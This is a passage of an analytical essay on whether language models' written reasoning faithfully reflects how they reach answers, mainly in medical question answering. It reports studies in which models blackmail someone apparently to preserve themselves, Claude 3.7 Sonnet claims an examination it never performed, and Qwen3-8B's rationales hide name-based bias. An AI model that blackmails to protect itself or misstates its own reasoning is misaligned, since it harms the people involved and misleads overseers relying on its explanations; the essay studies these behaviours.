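Deletions hurt more often than they helped. The paper reaches the opposite conclusion by subtracting one of the last two columns from the other, and Jiang and colleagues describe the two effects as about equally common. But one column is a percentage of right answers and the other a percentage of wrong ones. ChatGPT-5 started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Deletions hurt 5% of the right answers, or 4.6, and helped 31% of the wrong ones, or about 2.5, so they hurt nearly twice as often as they helped. The ratio is about three to one for Gemini and nearly five to one for Claude, which is why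 accuracy fell for all three. The models' answers therefore depended to some extent on the evidence they cited.

The deletions also removed less information than they seemed to. In the paper's example, a baby has "recurrent bacterial infections". The researchers blanked out that phrase, but the next sentence still reported that the baby had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. The model still had this information, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that it ignored the infections.

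The same problem arises when two different findings are each enough. In the made-up figures used earlier, either R's evidence or V's lifts the chance of a clot above the 15% that justifies a scan. Suppose a reasoner uses all of this evidence exactly as it should:

| Evidence removed | Chance of a clot | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | Scan |
| Surgery and calf | 31% | Scan |
| Low oxygen and clear lungs | 40% | Scan |
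| Both | 10% | No scan |

A test that deletes one reasoning step at a time can't distinguish a step the reasoner ignored from one that other evidence backs up. If two steps together determine a decision, but deleting either one alone doesn't change it, the test would label both unnecessary.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted steps from each model's rationale, then gave the model the question and the remaining steps and asked for the answer again. For Claude Opus 4.6 on 486 MedQA questions, only 1.7% of deletions changed the answer. They call such reasoning decorative. But the model could still read the whole case, and it had answered 93% of the questions correctly, so it may have worked out the missing step again.

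The paper does consider redundancy, arguing that if a model has k separate routes to an answer, at most one in k deletions can change that answer. It concludes that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes to explain why only 0.1% of deletions changed its answers about film reviews. This misreads the limit, which allows any rate below one in k, including zero. In the breathless patient's case, two routes are enough to bring the rate to zero.

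A high rate isn't necessarily a good sign either, because a model with low confidence in its answer will change it easily. On MedQA, deletions changed Nemotron-Ultra's answers 73% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 65% of the time, but the two models got only 26% and 42% of the questions right. Gemini's 42% is also hard to reconcile with the 89% that Afolabi and colleagues measured on questions from the same collection, so there may have been a fault in how the study collected answers.

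Macar and colleagues delete a step more effectively by letting the model rewrite its rationale from the point of the deletion, and repeating this until the deleted idea no longer comes back in any form. They used a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after a few attempts, and removing them barely affected the decision. Sentences about planning the blackmail were harder to remove and affected the decision more. A simpler deletion test had made all types of sentence look about equally important. For a medical question, researchers would also have to remove the finding from the case itself, and then test pairs of findings as well as single ones.

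### People's accounts of their own reasoning

Jiang and colleagues point out that medical education's tools, including R-IDEA and the Assessment of Reasoning Tool, are generally based on the assumption that what learners write or say is a meaningful account of their reasoning. Even when Wan and colleagues collected students' reasons for their SCT answers, they checked whether the reasons were correct and matched the answers. Those checks don't show that the reasons produced the answers.

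People can be wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Similarly, a doctor who suspects a clot could cite the patient's swollen calf when the real influence was a clot that a colleague had missed the week before.

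Asking a language model to explain itself more honestly may not help much. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* cites work by Zeng and colleagues in which models were often wrong about how a change to the prompt would affect their answers.

In one respect, faithfulness is easier to test in a model than in a person. A teacher can question a student and watch how they treat other patients, but if the teacher repeats a case with one fact changed, the student will remember the first version. Researchers can give a model hundreds of versions of a case, each in a new conversation.

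### What a sound but unfaithful rationale justifies

If R is sound but unfaithful, a doctor can still order the scan based on it, after checking what it says about the surgery and the calf against the patient's notes. The doctor should also read the rest of the notes, since a rationale written to support an answer already chosen may leave out evidence against it. If a CT angiogram had shown no clot that morning, everything in R would still be true, but the case for another scan would be much weaker.

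R gives the hospital little reason to trust the model's next recommendation, or to assume that it would have noticed if the calf had been normal. Arcuschin and colleagues consider rationales more useful for discounting bad outputs than for certifying good ones. In one of their examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of numbers in a competition maths problem, then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every remaining case. Its answer was correct, but a reader can see that the text contains no such examination.

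Readers cannot detect other influences from any single rationale. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, and changed only the name on each résumé to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. The name affected which reasons the model gave. An employer who read that an applicant was overqualified might find that reason sensible, and could discover the name's influence only by comparing the model's rationales for the same résumé under different names.
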